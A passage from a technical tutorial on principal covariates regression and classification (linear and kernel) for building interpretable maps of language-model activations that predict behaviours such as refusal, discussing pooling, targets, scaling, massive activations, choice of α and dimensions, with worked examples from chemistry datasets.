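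Max pooling takes the largest value in each column separately, so the result may be a vector that the network never computed, and one extreme token can determine much of it. Attention pooling, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* also tests, learns how much weight to give each token. It learns these weights from the target, so the researcher has to fit them on training prompts only. The reconstruction term then applies to activations that the pooling has already tailored to the target.

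Another option is to keep every token as its own row, which works if the target varies from token to token. With one refusal score per prompt, however, identical rows can have different targets. In a decoder-only model, two prompts that begin with the same ten words have identical activations for those words even if their refusal scores are very different, so no map could predict both scores from those rows.

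Some researchers pool over the model's answer instead of the prompt. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), for example, compares the last token with the average over 128 generated tokens. In a study of refusal, once the model has written that it can't help, the activations for those words contain the refusal itself, so a map that predicts refusal from them would show little about where it came from.

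### What to predict

An outside label, such as a rater's judgement that a prompt is harmful, tests whether the activations encode a distinction that people make, though the network may never act on it. A measured rate, such as the share of twenty runs in which the model refuses, tests whether the network's state before it answers predicts what it does. The model's output score, such as the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word, tests how early in the network an answer becomes readable.

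The output score needs only one pass through the network and has no sampling noise, but it can make the map circular. In most language models, the scores for the next word are a linear function of the normalised activation at the last layer. A linear regression on that activation can therefore reproduce the difference between two such scores exactly, so a prediction loss of zero there would simply follow from the network's architecture. The output score is more informative at earlier layers.

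Gilg and colleagues show how a behavioural target can differ from a label. They gave a model two tasks at a time, recorded which one it chose, and fitted a preference score to each task from those choices. On held-out tasks, their probe's predictions correlated with these scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B. They then applied the probe to answers to 500 harmful requests and 500 matched harmless ones. By default, answers to the harmless requests scored 4.52 higher on average, but when a prompt gave the model an evil persona, answers to the harmful requests scored 1.15 higher. A probe on a separate text-encoding model, trained on the same preference scores, still scored answers to the harmless requests higher. The label "harmful" is the same under both personas, so a map of harmfulness and a map of preference could look alike for the default persona and differ for the evil one.

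A measured rate also contains noise, which sets a floor on the prediction loss. If the prompts' true refusal rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each prompt is run twenty times, about 9% of the variance in the measured rates is sampling noise. Even a perfect map would then have a prediction loss of about 0.09 on held-out prompts. The floor rises to 0.29 with five runs per prompt and 0.67 with one. A loss of 0.7 could therefore result from a bad map or from too few runs.

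Rates often cluster near 0 and 1, and a transformation such as the log-odds may then suit a linear method better. Helfrecht and colleagues similarly took the logarithm of electronic mobility, a measure of how easily charge moves through a crystal. This made mobility easier to learn, though it was still difficult.

When a map has several targets, the prediction loss needs to be calculated separately for each. In one example, the data consisted of 311 crystals with two targets, energy and mobility, each of which could contribute about 0.5 to the loss. The kernel version of PCovR at α = 0 predicted energy well and mobility hardly at all, with losses of 0.04 and 0.48. The total of 0.52 could also have come from a mediocre fit to both.

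### Centring and scaling

Without rescaling, as the previous section showed, the larger matrix dominates the loss. If the total sums of squares are s_X and s_Y, the chosen α acts like

α s_X / (α s_X + (1 − α) s_Y)

The scikit-matter examples of Goscinski and colleagues assume that the user has already standardised both matrices.

Helfrecht and colleagues subtract each column's mean and then divide all of X by a single number, so the columns keep their relative sizes. Liu and colleagues instead scale every column of X to a variance of one, which makes sense for questionnaires and brain measurements, where the units may be arbitrary. Activation columns within a layer already share a scale, and giving them equal variance would magnify the ones that barely change from prompt to prompt. Dividing by a single number therefore seems the better default for activations, unless a few columns dominate.

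Helfrecht and colleagues scale each target in Y separately, so that all targets have equal variance and the total variance is one. Near-duplicate targets then count several times. With five measures of refusal and one of honesty, refusal would receive five sixths of the prediction weight, so it would be better to average the five refusal measures before scaling. The researcher should compute the means and scales from the training rows alone and apply them to the held-out rows.

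### A few very large activations

Language models often produce enormous values, called massive activations, in a few columns and at a few token positions, often the first. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that these values reached around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of the affected models, one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance, while models without such values needed hundreds.

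Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct each activation from a few learned directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the first component. The usual score, total variance explained, therefore understated the error outside that component by a factor of about 890.

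The same thing can happen to a PCovR map. If the first component holds a share w of the variance, then the reconstruction loss is

w × (loss on the first component) + (1 − w) × (loss on everything else)

Suppose that w is 0.999 and the first component is unrelated to refusal. At α = 0.5, a two-dimensional map would use one axis for the first component and the other for refusal. The reconstruction loss would be about 0.001, and the prediction loss would match a probe's. Both losses would look excellent, but the map would show almost nothing about how the prompts otherwise differ.

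A dominant component also changes the effect of α. Once one axis has captured it, the remaining axes have a reconstruction weight of α(1 − w) and a prediction weight of 1 − α, where w is the dominant component's share of the variance. For the shares that Delisle and Tan measured, the table shows the effective α on the remaining axes when the chosen α is 0.5, assuming that the target is unrelated to the first component.

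| Model | Variance in first component | Effective α for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 0.03 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 0.23 |

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cuts the first component's share from 97% to 3%. Leaving out the first token probably also explains why *Model Internal Sleuthing* found no huge values in a closely related model. But in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, so a researcher should check this share even on a matrix of last tokens.

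Extreme values are especially likely to distort averages over tokens. Suppose the first token always has a value of about 8,000 in one column and the other tokens have small values there. The column's average is about 400 for a 20-token prompt and 40 for a 200-token prompt, so the direction of greatest variance in X would mostly measure prompt length.

Several other remedies are available:

- **Dropping extreme rows.** Delisle and Tan discarded activations more than 5, 10 or 20 times as long as the median, which removed only about 0.8% of them at the early and middle layers they tested. In a public set of Qwen autoencoders, the error outside the first component had been 92–220 times the reported error, and the ratio fell to about 1.03.
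- **Scaling each row to length one.** *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) does this before centring the columns and running PCA. It discards the length of the activation, which may itself carry information.
- **Removing the first component.** Delisle and Tan subtracted it, trained the autoencoder on the rest and added it back afterwards. Their error on the rest fell by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model. With PCovR, the removed coordinate can go in a separate column beside the map, after a check on whether it predicts the target.

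Whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, would damage the map. All directions would then contribute equally to reconstruction, so with one target the first axis would be the regression axis and nothing would determine the second.

A large component may still be useful to the network even if it is removed from the map. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with a separate, protected channel for their output, built to test whether massive activations are an accident of the usual design. The same kind of outlier appeared in that channel and became stronger under pressure to keep the channel sparse. The paper takes this as evidence that the outliers have a function. They also occur outside language models. In the vision model DINOv2-base, Delisle and Tan found that one component accounted for 96.2% of the variance.

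Variance is an imperfect measure of importance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) replaced GPT-2's activations with their projections onto the top principal components and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity was 524 with 64 components, which held about 99% of the variance, and still 145 with 256 components, which held about 99.9%. So even a very low reconstruction loss doesn't show that a map has kept the information the network uses.

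### Choosing α

The crystal data of Helfrecht and colleagues provide the clearest published case for an intermediate α. On the held-out half of the 25,600 atoms, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduced the prediction loss by 0.82 and added 0.13 to the reconstruction loss. Lowering it further to 0 reduced the prediction loss by only 0.001 and added another 0.38 to the reconstruction loss, so almost anyone would choose a value near the middle for these data.

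Helfrecht and colleagues propose choosing the α that minimises the sum of the two losses, unless there is a reason to favour one of them. On training data with no ridge penalty, this rule gives α = 0.5 for any dataset. The sum is exactly twice the PCovR loss at α = 0.5, and the map fitted at α = 0.5 minimises that loss by definition, so no other α can produce a lower sum.

Their reported values do vary, from 0.4 to 0.6 for linear PCovR and from 0.5 to 0.65 for the kernel version. The variation must come from the ridge penalty and from the use of held-out data. The highest values of all belong to the smallest dataset, the 311 crystals. That would make sense if a regression on so few samples overfits, so that more weight on reconstruction helps on new data. The "best" α also involves quite different sacrifices in different datasets:

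| Data | Samples | Best α | Prediction loss, α = 0 → best | Reconstruction loss, α = 1 → best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon structures | 10,874 | 0.5 | 0.071 → 0.075 | 0.238 → 0.444 |
| Zeolite frameworks | 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.069 → 0.121 | 0.244 → 0.429 |
| Arginine dipeptide shapes | 4,217 | 0.55 | 0.012 → 0.013 | 0.435 → 0.549 |
| Azaphenacene crystals | 311 | 0.6 | 0.463 → 0.554 | 0.374 → 0.511 |

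For the zeolites, following the rule means accepting a prediction loss three quarters higher than the regression's. Someone who cared mainly about prediction would reject that. The sum gives one percentage point of variance in X the same weight as one in Y, which is a value judgement that can't be derived from the data.

The sum of the losses can also be nearly flat around its minimum. In the two-feature example of the previous section, the sum is 0.47 at α = 0.4, 0.45 at α = 0.5 and 0.47 at α = 0.6. Over the same range, the prediction loss rises from 0.07 to 0.25. A little noise in the sum could therefore change the chosen α and lead to a noticeably different map.

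Vervloet, Van Deun and colleagues (2013), in *On the selection of the weighting parameter value in Principal Covariates Regression*, studied how to choose α using simulations with known components. The best α depended on the number of predictors and on how noisy the predictors were compared with the target, among other things, which is a good reason to distrust any universal value. In these simulations, α mattered most under three conditions: components that differ greatly in strength and relevance, about as many observations as predictors, and a target with moderate or high error. Activations often meet the first condition, a few thousand prompts with 4,096 columns would meet the second, and measured behaviours often meet the third. The choice of α may therefore matter more for neural networks than for many of the chemists' datasets.

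Maximum likelihood can estimate α from the data, but it is better suited to prediction with many components than to maps. Liu and colleagues used it and got α = 0.97 for a questionnaire with 36 items and 0.997 for brain scans with 4,950 measurements per person. They note that the method is essentially PCA at 0.997. The numbers of predictors and targets mostly explain these values. If every column has independent noise in the same proportion, likelihood gives each column equal weight, and α is p/(p + q) for p predictors and q targets. That is 36/37 = 0.973 for the questionnaire and 4,950/4,957 = 0.999 for the brain scans, which had seven targets. For 4,096 activation columns and one refusal score, α would be 0.9998, and a two-dimensional map would be nearly identical to a PCA plot. The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful for activations, whose columns are strongly correlated.

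Choosing α by cross-validated prediction has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't take reconstruction into account. In *A structured overview of simultaneous component based data integration*, Van Deun, Smilde and colleagues (2009) report unsatisfactory results from simulations and real data, where the weight ended up close to zero or one. They used an unrestricted version of PCovR, in which the map coordinates need not be combinations of the columns of X, but the figures of Helfrecht and colleagues suggest that the ordinary version has the same tendency. In seven of their eight linear fits, α = 0 had a lower held-out prediction loss than either the "best" α or α = 1. Goscinski and colleagues report an exception for oxygen atoms in ice, where intermediate values improved prediction as well.

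Goscinski and colleagues recommend α ≈ 0.5 for visualisation, on properly standardised data. For activations, a map at α = 0.5 may be closer to a probe than a user expects. A principal component that explains a share v of the variance has weight αv in the PCovR matrix. A target unrelated to that component has weight (1 − α)R², where R² is the share of the target's variance that the regression explains. Suppose massive activations have been removed and the largest component explains 3% of the variance. At α = 0.5, that component has weight 0.015, while a target with an R² of 0.8 has weight 0.4. The first axis would then be almost exactly the ridge probe, and the second would be close to the first principal component of the remaining variation.

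Such a map can still be useful, but a more even mixture would need a larger α. Multiple factor analysis, also described in Van Deun and colleagues' 2009 overview, divides each table by its largest singular value so that the strongest direction in each counts equally. For a single target, this is equivalent to setting α to 1/(1 + v), where v is the largest component's share of the variance. This gives an α of 0.97 when that share is 3%, 0.79 when it is 27%, and about 0.5 when it is nearly 100%.

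The goal is a map that predicts about as well as a probe while showing as much other structure as possible. A sensible way to choose α is to fit a range of values, including some above 0.9, and take the largest whose held-out prediction loss is within one standard error of the lowest. This adapts a standard rule for choosing ridge penalties, and nobody seems to have tested it for PCovR. It also helps to compare the maps for neighbouring values of α, because a cluster that appears at only one of them deserves little trust.

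### How many dimensions

Two dimensions are easy to plot, but they may be too few for predicting several targets, as they were for the twelve molecular properties in the previous section. When Helfrecht and colleagues increased the number of dimensions from two to twelve, the prediction loss of kernel PCovR fell from 0.39 to 0.08, an even larger improvement than for linear PCovR.

They still drew the results in two dimensions. They fitted twelve dimensions at α = 0, recorded how much each one reduced the error for each property, and plotted each property on the two dimensions that reduced its error most. An interpretability researcher studying several behaviours could do the same, with one small plot for each. Extra dimensions leave the first two unchanged, so starting with many does no harm.

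Predicting a single behaviour takes only one axis. The other dimensions help reconstruct the activations, and a map with only two or three dimensions will probably miss much of their variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) plots activations on a plane much like a PCovR map with a small α. One axis is the direction of a probe that separates true from false statements, and the other is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it. Across nine tasks, the plane captured 15% to 48% of the variance, averaging 34%, and the truth direction alone captured as little as 0.5%. Reconstruction losses between 0.5 and 0.85 are therefore normal for a flat map of activations, and a loss near zero is a reason to check for massive activations.

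The effect of α also depends on the number of dimensions. On the ice data, Goscinski and colleagues found that α had a large effect on prediction when the map had few dimensions, but that the losses for all values of α converged as the number of dimensions increased. A value of α chosen for a ten-dimensional fit may therefore be wrong for a two-dimensional plot.

Liu and colleagues developed a version of PCovR that selects the number of dimensions during fitting. It penalizes the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of one dimension. The method computes all the dimensions, subtracts a constant λ from each singular value, and drops every dimension whose value falls to zero or below. The remaining dimensions keep their directions, but their contributions shrink.

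The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the modified Gram matrix from ordinary PCovR, computed with unpenalised regression. In the two-feature example at α = 0.5, the eigenvalues were 0.773 and 0.227, so the singular values are 0.88 and 0.48. Setting λ = 0.3 would reduce the singular values to 0.58 and 0.18 and keep both dimensions, while λ = 0.5 would keep only the first. Plotted points would have the same coordinates as in ordinary PCovR, because the penalty affects only the number of dimensions and the size of the reconstructions and predictions.

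Cross-validation chooses λ. In simulations with four true components, every variant tended to select too many. The most accurate one used only prediction error to choose λ, taking the largest value whose error was within one standard error of the lowest. In a harder simulation, X also contained six components unrelated to the target. The method selected between four and ten components, and the number was closest to four with a single target and little noise.

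On the depression questionnaire, principal covariates regression kept about four dimensions and predicted as well as ridge regression. On the brain scans, the final model kept 132 dimensions, too many to inspect on a plot. When Liu and colleagues fitted the seven brain-scan targets separately, ridge regression predicted better on average. For example, it explained 25% of the variance in age, compared with 14% for principal covariates regression. The method starts with an unpenalised regression, which seems a serious drawback for choosing axes when activations have more columns than rows. It may be more useful for checking how many dimensions the data support than for drawing the map.

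### A default procedure

The following is a reasonable starting point for mapping one behaviour in a decoder-only language model:

1. Run each prompt about twenty times and record the rate of the behaviour. Estimate how much of the variance in the rates is sampling noise.
2. Store the activation at the last token before the answer, for every layer. Set aside some of the prompts.
3. Fit a ridge regression at each layer and keep the layer with the lowest cross-validated prediction loss on the training prompts.
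4. Check how much variance the first principal component holds. If it holds more than about half, look for massive activations and drop the extreme rows or remove the component.
5. Centre the columns, divide X by one number and Y by another so that each has a total variance of one, and apply the same numbers to the held-out prompts.
6. Fit PCovR with two dimensions and the ridge penalty from step 3, for α from 0.1 to 0.99. By cross-validation, take the largest α that predicts within one standard error of the best.
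7. Compare the map's prediction loss on the held-out prompts with that of the full ridge regression. If the map is much worse, add dimensions and plot them in pairs.
8. Publish both losses with the map, along with the layer, the token position, α and anything removed in step 4.

The one-half threshold in step 4 is a rule of thumb. The procedure limits some overfitting, but it doesn't replace tests on shuffled targets and new kinds of prompts.

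## Categories and curved relations

The procedure in the previous section predicts a rate, such as the share of twenty runs in which a model refuses. Other behaviours fall into categories with no natural order, such as refusing a request, complying with it or asking a clarifying question. A behaviour can also vary smoothly but nonlinearly with the activations, for example if the model asks for clarification only when some internal quantity is in a middle range.

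Principal covariates classification (PCovC) adapts PCovR to categories, and kernel PCovR adapts it to curved relations. Their published tests used molecular fingerprints, X-ray spectra, tables of chemical properties, hand-made descriptors of atomic positions, and pixels. None used a network's activations, so the applications to networks described below are all inferences.

### Why class numbers make a poor target

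Suppose a researcher codes refusing as 0, complying as 1 and asking a question as 2, and the activations form three equally common clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Linear regression then finds an axis running from the refusals to the questions, with the compliant answers halfway along. If the researcher swaps the codes for complying and asking, the axis turns by 60 degrees and the questions move to the middle. The activations haven't changed, so at small α the map would mostly reflect an arbitrary choice of codes.

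Giving each class its own column of zeros and ones removes the false order, and PCovR can use these columns as Y. For two classes, a single column of zeros and ones is enough. But squared error is still an odd way to score a category. If the correct value is 1, it penalizes predictions of 1.8 and 0.2 equally, although only 1.8 is on the right side of the boundary.

Logistic regression avoids this problem. It models the log-odds of a class, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a linear function of the inputs, and its loss keeps falling as the score for the correct class rises. Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *Logistic regression with sparse common and distinctive covariates*, put this loss directly into PCovR in place of the squared prediction error. They divide it by the loss of a model without predictors, which puts it on a scale comparable to that of the reconstruction loss. (Their α is the weight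 on prediction, the reverse of the convention here.)

The combined loss no longer has an exact solution. Park and colleagues' algorithm solves for the loadings and regression coefficients with the weights fixed, then updates the weights with the loadings and coefficients fixed, and repeats. It can get stuck in a local minimum, so Park and colleagues recommend several random starting points plus one taken from ordinary PCovR. Two researchers could therefore get different maps from the same data.

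The method also accepts predictors in blocks, such as questionnaire answers and genetic data. Its penalties set many weights to exactly zero, so a map coordinate may use only one block. In a simulated example with 100 observations and two blocks of 15 predictors, it correctly identified which coordinates belonged to one block and which to both, and it classified 92 of 100 new observations correctly. If each block held the activations of one layer, the same penalties might show whether a behaviour depends on one layer or several. But with thousands of columns per layer, the results would probably depend even more on the starting point.

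### Using a classifier's scores

Christian Jorgensen, Arthur Lin, Rhushil Vasavada and Rose Cersonsky found a way to keep the exact solution. Their method, PCovC, which they introduced in *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, trains an ordinary classifier first and uses its scores as the target:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the class labels from X.
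2. Multiply X by the classifier's weights. The result is Z, which has one row per input and one column of scores per class (or a single column for two classes).
3. Take the top eigenvectors of the modified Gram matrix K̃ = α XXᵀ + (1 − α) ZZᵀ as the map coordinates.
4. Train a second classifier to predict the labels from the map coordinates.

The only change to the matrix is that Z replaces the regression estimate Ŷ. Since Z is also a linear function of X, the rest of the derivation still holds. But the map minimises squared error in the scores, so it isn't necessarily the two-dimensional map that classifies best.

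Different classifiers produce different scores and therefore different maps. The paper shows this with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements from three species. At α = 0.5, ridge classification, logistic regression, a support vector classifier and a perceptron (a single-layer network) each produced a different map. Anyone publishing a PCovC map should therefore name the classifier. The method as it stands doesn't work with decision trees and ensembles, because they don't produce a single matrix of scores.

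The scores also need scaling. Suppose that X has a total variance of one and the log-odds have a standard deviation of 5, which is plausible when a classifier separates two classes well. The log-odds then have a variance of 25, and an α of 0.5 acts like 0.04. scikit-matter's *Source code for skmatter.decomposition._pcovc* leaves the scores unscaled by default and warns if any column's variance exceeds 1.5. It doesn't warn if the variance is too small, which can happen with a heavily penalised classifier. With a variance of 0.01, an α of 0.5 would act like 0.99, and the map would be almost pure PCA. Setting `scale_z=True` avoids both problems.

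scikit-matter also accepts classifier weights that the user supplies. An image classifier usually ends in a linear layer that turns the last activation into one score per class, so a researcher could use that layer's own weights in step 2. The map would then show the boundaries that the network itself draws, including its mistakes, instead of boundaries that a new classifier learned from human labels. As with the output scores in the previous section, predicting Z well at that layer would be no achievement, because the network's architecture guarantees it.

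### How many dimensions the scores need

With two classes, Z has one column, so PCovC behaves like PCovR with a single target, and at α = 0 nothing determines the second axis. With a small positive α, such as 0.05, the first axis can keep nearly all of the classifier's accuracy while the second shows the largest remaining differences among the inputs.

With C classes, the scores vary in up to C dimensions, and often in only C − 1 because they add up to a constant. In that case three classes fit on a plane, but ten generally don't. If ten classes were all equally far apart, their average scores would spread evenly over nine dimensions, and a flat map could show only two ninths of the squared distance between them. The scatter within each class would stay as wide along each axis of the map as it was in the full space, so the classes would overlap more.

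One map can use several sets of labels. Their columns of scores all go into Z, and two inputs count as similar if their scores agree across all the sets. A researcher could label each response as a refusal or not and, separately, as truthful or not, without defining four combined classes.

### Toxic molecules and sulfur spectra

The toxicity experiment in *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems* resembles a study of a rare behaviour. It used 6,357 compounds that had been tested in a laboratory for interference with acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that ends signals between nerve cells. Each row of X is a fingerprint of 2,048 zeros and ones that encodes how a molecule's atoms connect. The classifier was trained on 5,807 compounds and tested on the other 550.

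Only 36 of the test compounds were toxic. Logistic regression on the full fingerprints identified 17 of them and wrongly flagged 9 others. Logistic regression on the two-dimensional PCA map classified every compound as non-toxic. Yet their accuracies were similar, at 94.9% and 93.5%. If a model refuses only a few percent of prompts, overall accuracy will be just as misleading, so a researcher should report the share of refusals correctly predicted from the map.

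As α fell, the PCovC map separated toxic from harmless compounds more clearly, and a classifier trained on the map's two coordinates eventually outperformed one trained on the full fingerprints. The best α was well below 0.5, which the paper attributes to the imbalance between the classes. The map's classifier may have done better because it overfits less with only two inputs. The difference could also be due to chance, since the test set had only 36 toxic compounds.

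The paper then used a map at α = 0.05 to look for changes that make a harmless molecule toxic. It measured distances in the first eight map dimensions and picked out the pairs of toxic and harmless compounds that lay closest together. The eight pairs it displays differ in small ways, such as an added hydrocarbon group, a swapped functional group or an added fluorine atom. The same search would work for prompts. Neighbouring pairs in which one prompt was refused and the other answered would suggest which details matter to the decision, and a researcher could test them by editing the prompts.

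A further test used three assays of the same pathway and 5,767 compounds. The first assay marked 8.5% of the compounds as toxic, the second 3.3% and the third 2.5%. A map of the second assay alone mixed compounds that were toxic only in the first assay with the harmless ones. The clearest map combined the first two assays and showed a separate boundary for each.

The second dataset consists of 769 X-ray absorption spectra of molecules containing sulfur, computed from quantum theory and split into 717 for training and 52 for testing. The paper classified the spectra by the sulfur's oxidation state, its type of bond, and whether it belonged to an aromatic system (roughly, a ring with shared electrons). It compared PCovC with PCA and with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that spread the class averages far apart relative to the scatter within each class.

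Oxidation state produced the largest differences between spectra, so two principal components were enough to classify every test spectrum correctly. The other properties were harder to read from two dimensions:

| Property | PCA | Discriminant analysis | PCovC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bond (five classes) | 87% | 85% | 92% |
| Aromatic or not | 48% | 73% | 78% |

PCA did no better than chance on aromaticity because its axes mostly followed oxidation state and bond type. It failed in the same way on the small networks of Lampinen and colleagues. Even a small weight on classification can help. For bond type, the best α was 0.95, which gives classification a weight of 0.05.

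PCovC's advantage over discriminant analysis is less certain. On aromaticity it amounts to two or three spectra out of 52. In the 2025 version of the paper, α was chosen to maximise accuracy on the test spectra, an advantage the other two methods didn't have. The paper attributes the gap to discriminant analysis squeezing the training points of each class together and overfitting, whereas the classifier inside PCovC has a penalty. Discriminant analysis can have a penalty too, and a comparison with that version would show how much of the gain comes from the reconstruction term.

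The stronger argument for PCovC is that, with two classes, it adds a second axis that shows variation within them. Discriminant analysis gives at most C − 1 axes for C classes, so a two-class map is a line and hides other differences, as a probe's axis does. Supervised PCA, which the paper also tries on the toxicity data, has a similar limit in one common version. That version maximises the covariance between the coordinates and the labels, and with two classes it produces one axis, along the difference between the class averages.

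### Handwritten digits and UMAP

PCovC did less well on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points on a plane so that linked points stay close, separated the ten digits better in two dimensions. This is expected, because the differences between the digits span about nine dimensions and PCovC has to flatten them with a single linear projection. UMAP can bend and tear the data to put each digit in its own cluster.

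UMAP produces separate islands, but its axes have no meaning and the distances between its clusters are unreliable. It also has no weights for computing a position from an activation and no loadings to try as steering vectors. PCovC seems better for a behaviour with two or three categories. For ten or more, several PCovC plots of different pairs of dimensions would keep the linear axes but be tedious to read.

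Researchers can also run PCovC before UMAP, as many analysts do with PCA. On the digits, first reducing the images to a few dimensions with PCovC gave a better result. A researcher could compute ten or twenty PCovC coordinates from activations, measure the losses on those, and use UMAP only to draw the picture. PCovC uses the labels to separate the classes, which guarantees some separation among the training inputs, so the researcher should judge the picture on held-out inputs.

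Speed is unlikely to determine which method to use. In the paper's timings on synthetic data, PCovC was competitive with other linear methods and could be faster than UMAP unless the data had very many columns. The tests went up to 5,000 columns, so activations from a layer 4,096 numbers wide would be near the slow end of the tested range.

### Replacing dot products with a kernel

PCovR and PCovC find straight axes in activation space. Suppose a model asks for clarification when an internal quantity x is close to zero, but not when x is strongly positive or negative. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, its correlation with asking is zero, so no linear map will use x to predict asking. A linear method would succeed if x² were also included as a column.

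A kernel adds such columns without writing them out. It is a function k(x, x′) that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals the dot product of two longer lists of features, φ(x) and φ(x′). For a single number x, one example is

k(x, x′) = (1 + xx′)² = 1 + 2xx′ + x²x′²

which is the dot product of (1, √2x, x²) and (1, √2x′, x′²). The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), corresponds to an infinitely long list, but computing it takes only the distance between two inputs.

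To derive kernel PCovR, Helfrecht and colleagues replace X with a matrix Φ whose rows are these feature lists. The Gram matrix XXᵀ then becomes the kernel matrix K = ΦΦᵀ, whose entries are just kernel values. The regression needs one more step. Ridge regression on Φ has the weights

(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ΦᵀY = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y

The two sides are equal for any Φ, and the right-hand side is useful because multiplying it by Φ gives predictions that depend only on K:

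Ŷ = K(K + λI)⁻¹Y

This is kernel ridge regression. Substituting both pieces into the modified Gram matrix gives

K̃ = α K + (1 − α) ŶŶᵀ

and its top eigenvectors are the map coordinates, as before. At α = 1 the map is kernel PCA, and near α = 0 it approaches kernel ridge regression. For categories, scikit-matter's *Source code for skmatter.decomposition._kernel_pcovc* trains a linear classifier on the rows of K and puts its scores in place of Ŷ.

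The features in Φ need centring, as activations do. The analyst can do this without knowing Φ, by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry of K and adding back the overall average. scikit-matter's *Source code for skmatter.decomposition._kernel_pcovr* skips this step by default. Gaussian kernel values are all positive, so without centring the first axis could mostly reflect their shared average.

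The width parameter γ also has to suit the data. A very small γ makes the centred Gaussian kernel nearly proportional to the ordinary dot product, so the map is nearly linear. If γ is very large, each input resembles only itself, and the map can't generalise. The materials experiment described below used γ = 0.01 with 136 columns, each scaled to a variance of one. The average squared distance between two rows is then 272, which gives a kernel value of about 0.07. With 4,096 such columns, the average squared distance is 8,192, and the same γ would give a value of about 10⁻³⁶. Reusing that γ for activations would make almost every pair of prompts look completely unrelated, so researchers have to choose a new value, preferably by cross-validation.

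### What the kernel gains

On the 25,600 atoms in organic crystals, the kernel reduced PCovR's prediction loss from 0.112 to 0.026. Results on Helfrecht and colleagues' other datasets were mixed. The table gives prediction losses on held-out data, each at the α with the lowest sum of losses.

| Data | Map dimensions | Linear PCovR | Kernel PCovR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms in organic crystals | 2 | 0.112 | 0.026 |
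| Carbon structures | 2 | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| Arginine dipeptide shapes | 2 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Zeolite building blocks | 2 | 0.084 | 0.046 |
| Small molecules (QM9) | 12 | 0.130 | 0.083 |
| Small molecules (QM9) | 2 | 0.395 | 0.389 |
| Zeolite frameworks | 2 | 0.121 | 0.132 |
| Azaphenacene crystals | 2 | 0.554 | 0.558 |

They describe the typical improvement as a factor of two, but the last three rows show essentially none. For the small molecules, two dimensions can't represent twelve properties, whatever the kernel. The azaphenacene dataset had only about 155 training crystals, and one of its two targets was nearly impossible to predict. At α = 0, where only prediction matters, the kernel version did worse than the linear one on these crystals, with a loss of 0.518 compared to 0.463. A study with a few hundred prompts might have the same problem.

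Reconstruction losses don't allow a similar comparison. In the kernel version, they measure how well the map recovers Φ, so a low loss doesn't mean the map preserves the activations themselves.

The kernel version of PCovC has one published test, in *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*. The task was to tell metals from non-metals among 4,916 inorganic materials, each described by 136 numbers that summarise properties of its elements. After training on 3,932 materials with a support vector classifier and α = 0.1, the method classified 90% of the other 984 correctly. Kernel discriminant analysis classified 88% correctly and kernel PCA 65%. The lead over discriminant analysis is modest, at about 20 materials, but the gap to kernel PCA is far too large to be chance.

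This experiment also suggests interpreting curved axes by correlating each of the 136 properties with each map coordinate. Electronegativity and ionisation energy, which describe how strongly atoms attract and hold electrons, correlated strongly with the first axis of kernel PCA. In kernel PCovC, they correlated strongly with the second axis but only weakly to moderately with the first. The number of p electrons correlated strongly with the first axis of kernel PCovC. So the properties that varied most in the data were mostly not the ones the classifier associated with being a metal.

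The columns of an activation matrix have no such names. A researcher could instead correlate the map coordinates with known facts about the prompts, such as topic, length, language or the scores of existing probes. These correlations can suggest what an axis represents, but they will miss anything the researcher didn't think to measure.

### The cost of a large kernel matrix

K has one row and one column per input, so its size grows with the square of the number of inputs. In double precision, it takes 8 megabytes for 1,000 prompts and about 1.3 gigabytes for the 12,800 training atoms in the crystal data. For 200,000 tokens, linear PCovR avoids a 320-gigabyte matrix by switching to the covariance version. This isn't possible with a Gaussian kernel, because Φ then has infinitely many columns. Mapping a new input also requires its kernel value with every training input, so the user must keep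 all the training activations.

Helfrecht and colleagues therefore developed a sparse version based on the Nyström approximation. It selects a small active set of M inputs and describes every other input by its similarity to those. If K_NM contains the kernel values between all N inputs and the active ones, and K_MM those among the active ones, then

K ≈ K_NM K_MM⁻¹ K_NMᵀ

This amounts to replacing Φ with a matrix that has only M columns, so the covariance version of PCovR works as usual. With 1,000 active tokens, the kernel values for 200,000 tokens would take up 1.6 gigabytes.

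With an active set of 50 atoms, the crystal map kept its overall appearance but predicted less accurately than ordinary linear regression. Sparse kernel regression without any map had the same error, so the small active set caused the problem, not the reduction to two dimensions. A larger active set would reduce the error. A sparse map can look right but predict badly, which is another reason to publish the losses with the plot.

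Choosing active points by farthest point sampling, as Helfrecht and colleagues did for the crystals, could cause a problem specific to networks. The method repeatedly adds the input farthest from those already chosen, so on raw activations it would probably pick the rows with massive activations first and fill much of the active set with them. Removing those rows beforehand, as the previous section recommends for linear maps, seems even more important here.

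### An axis without a direction

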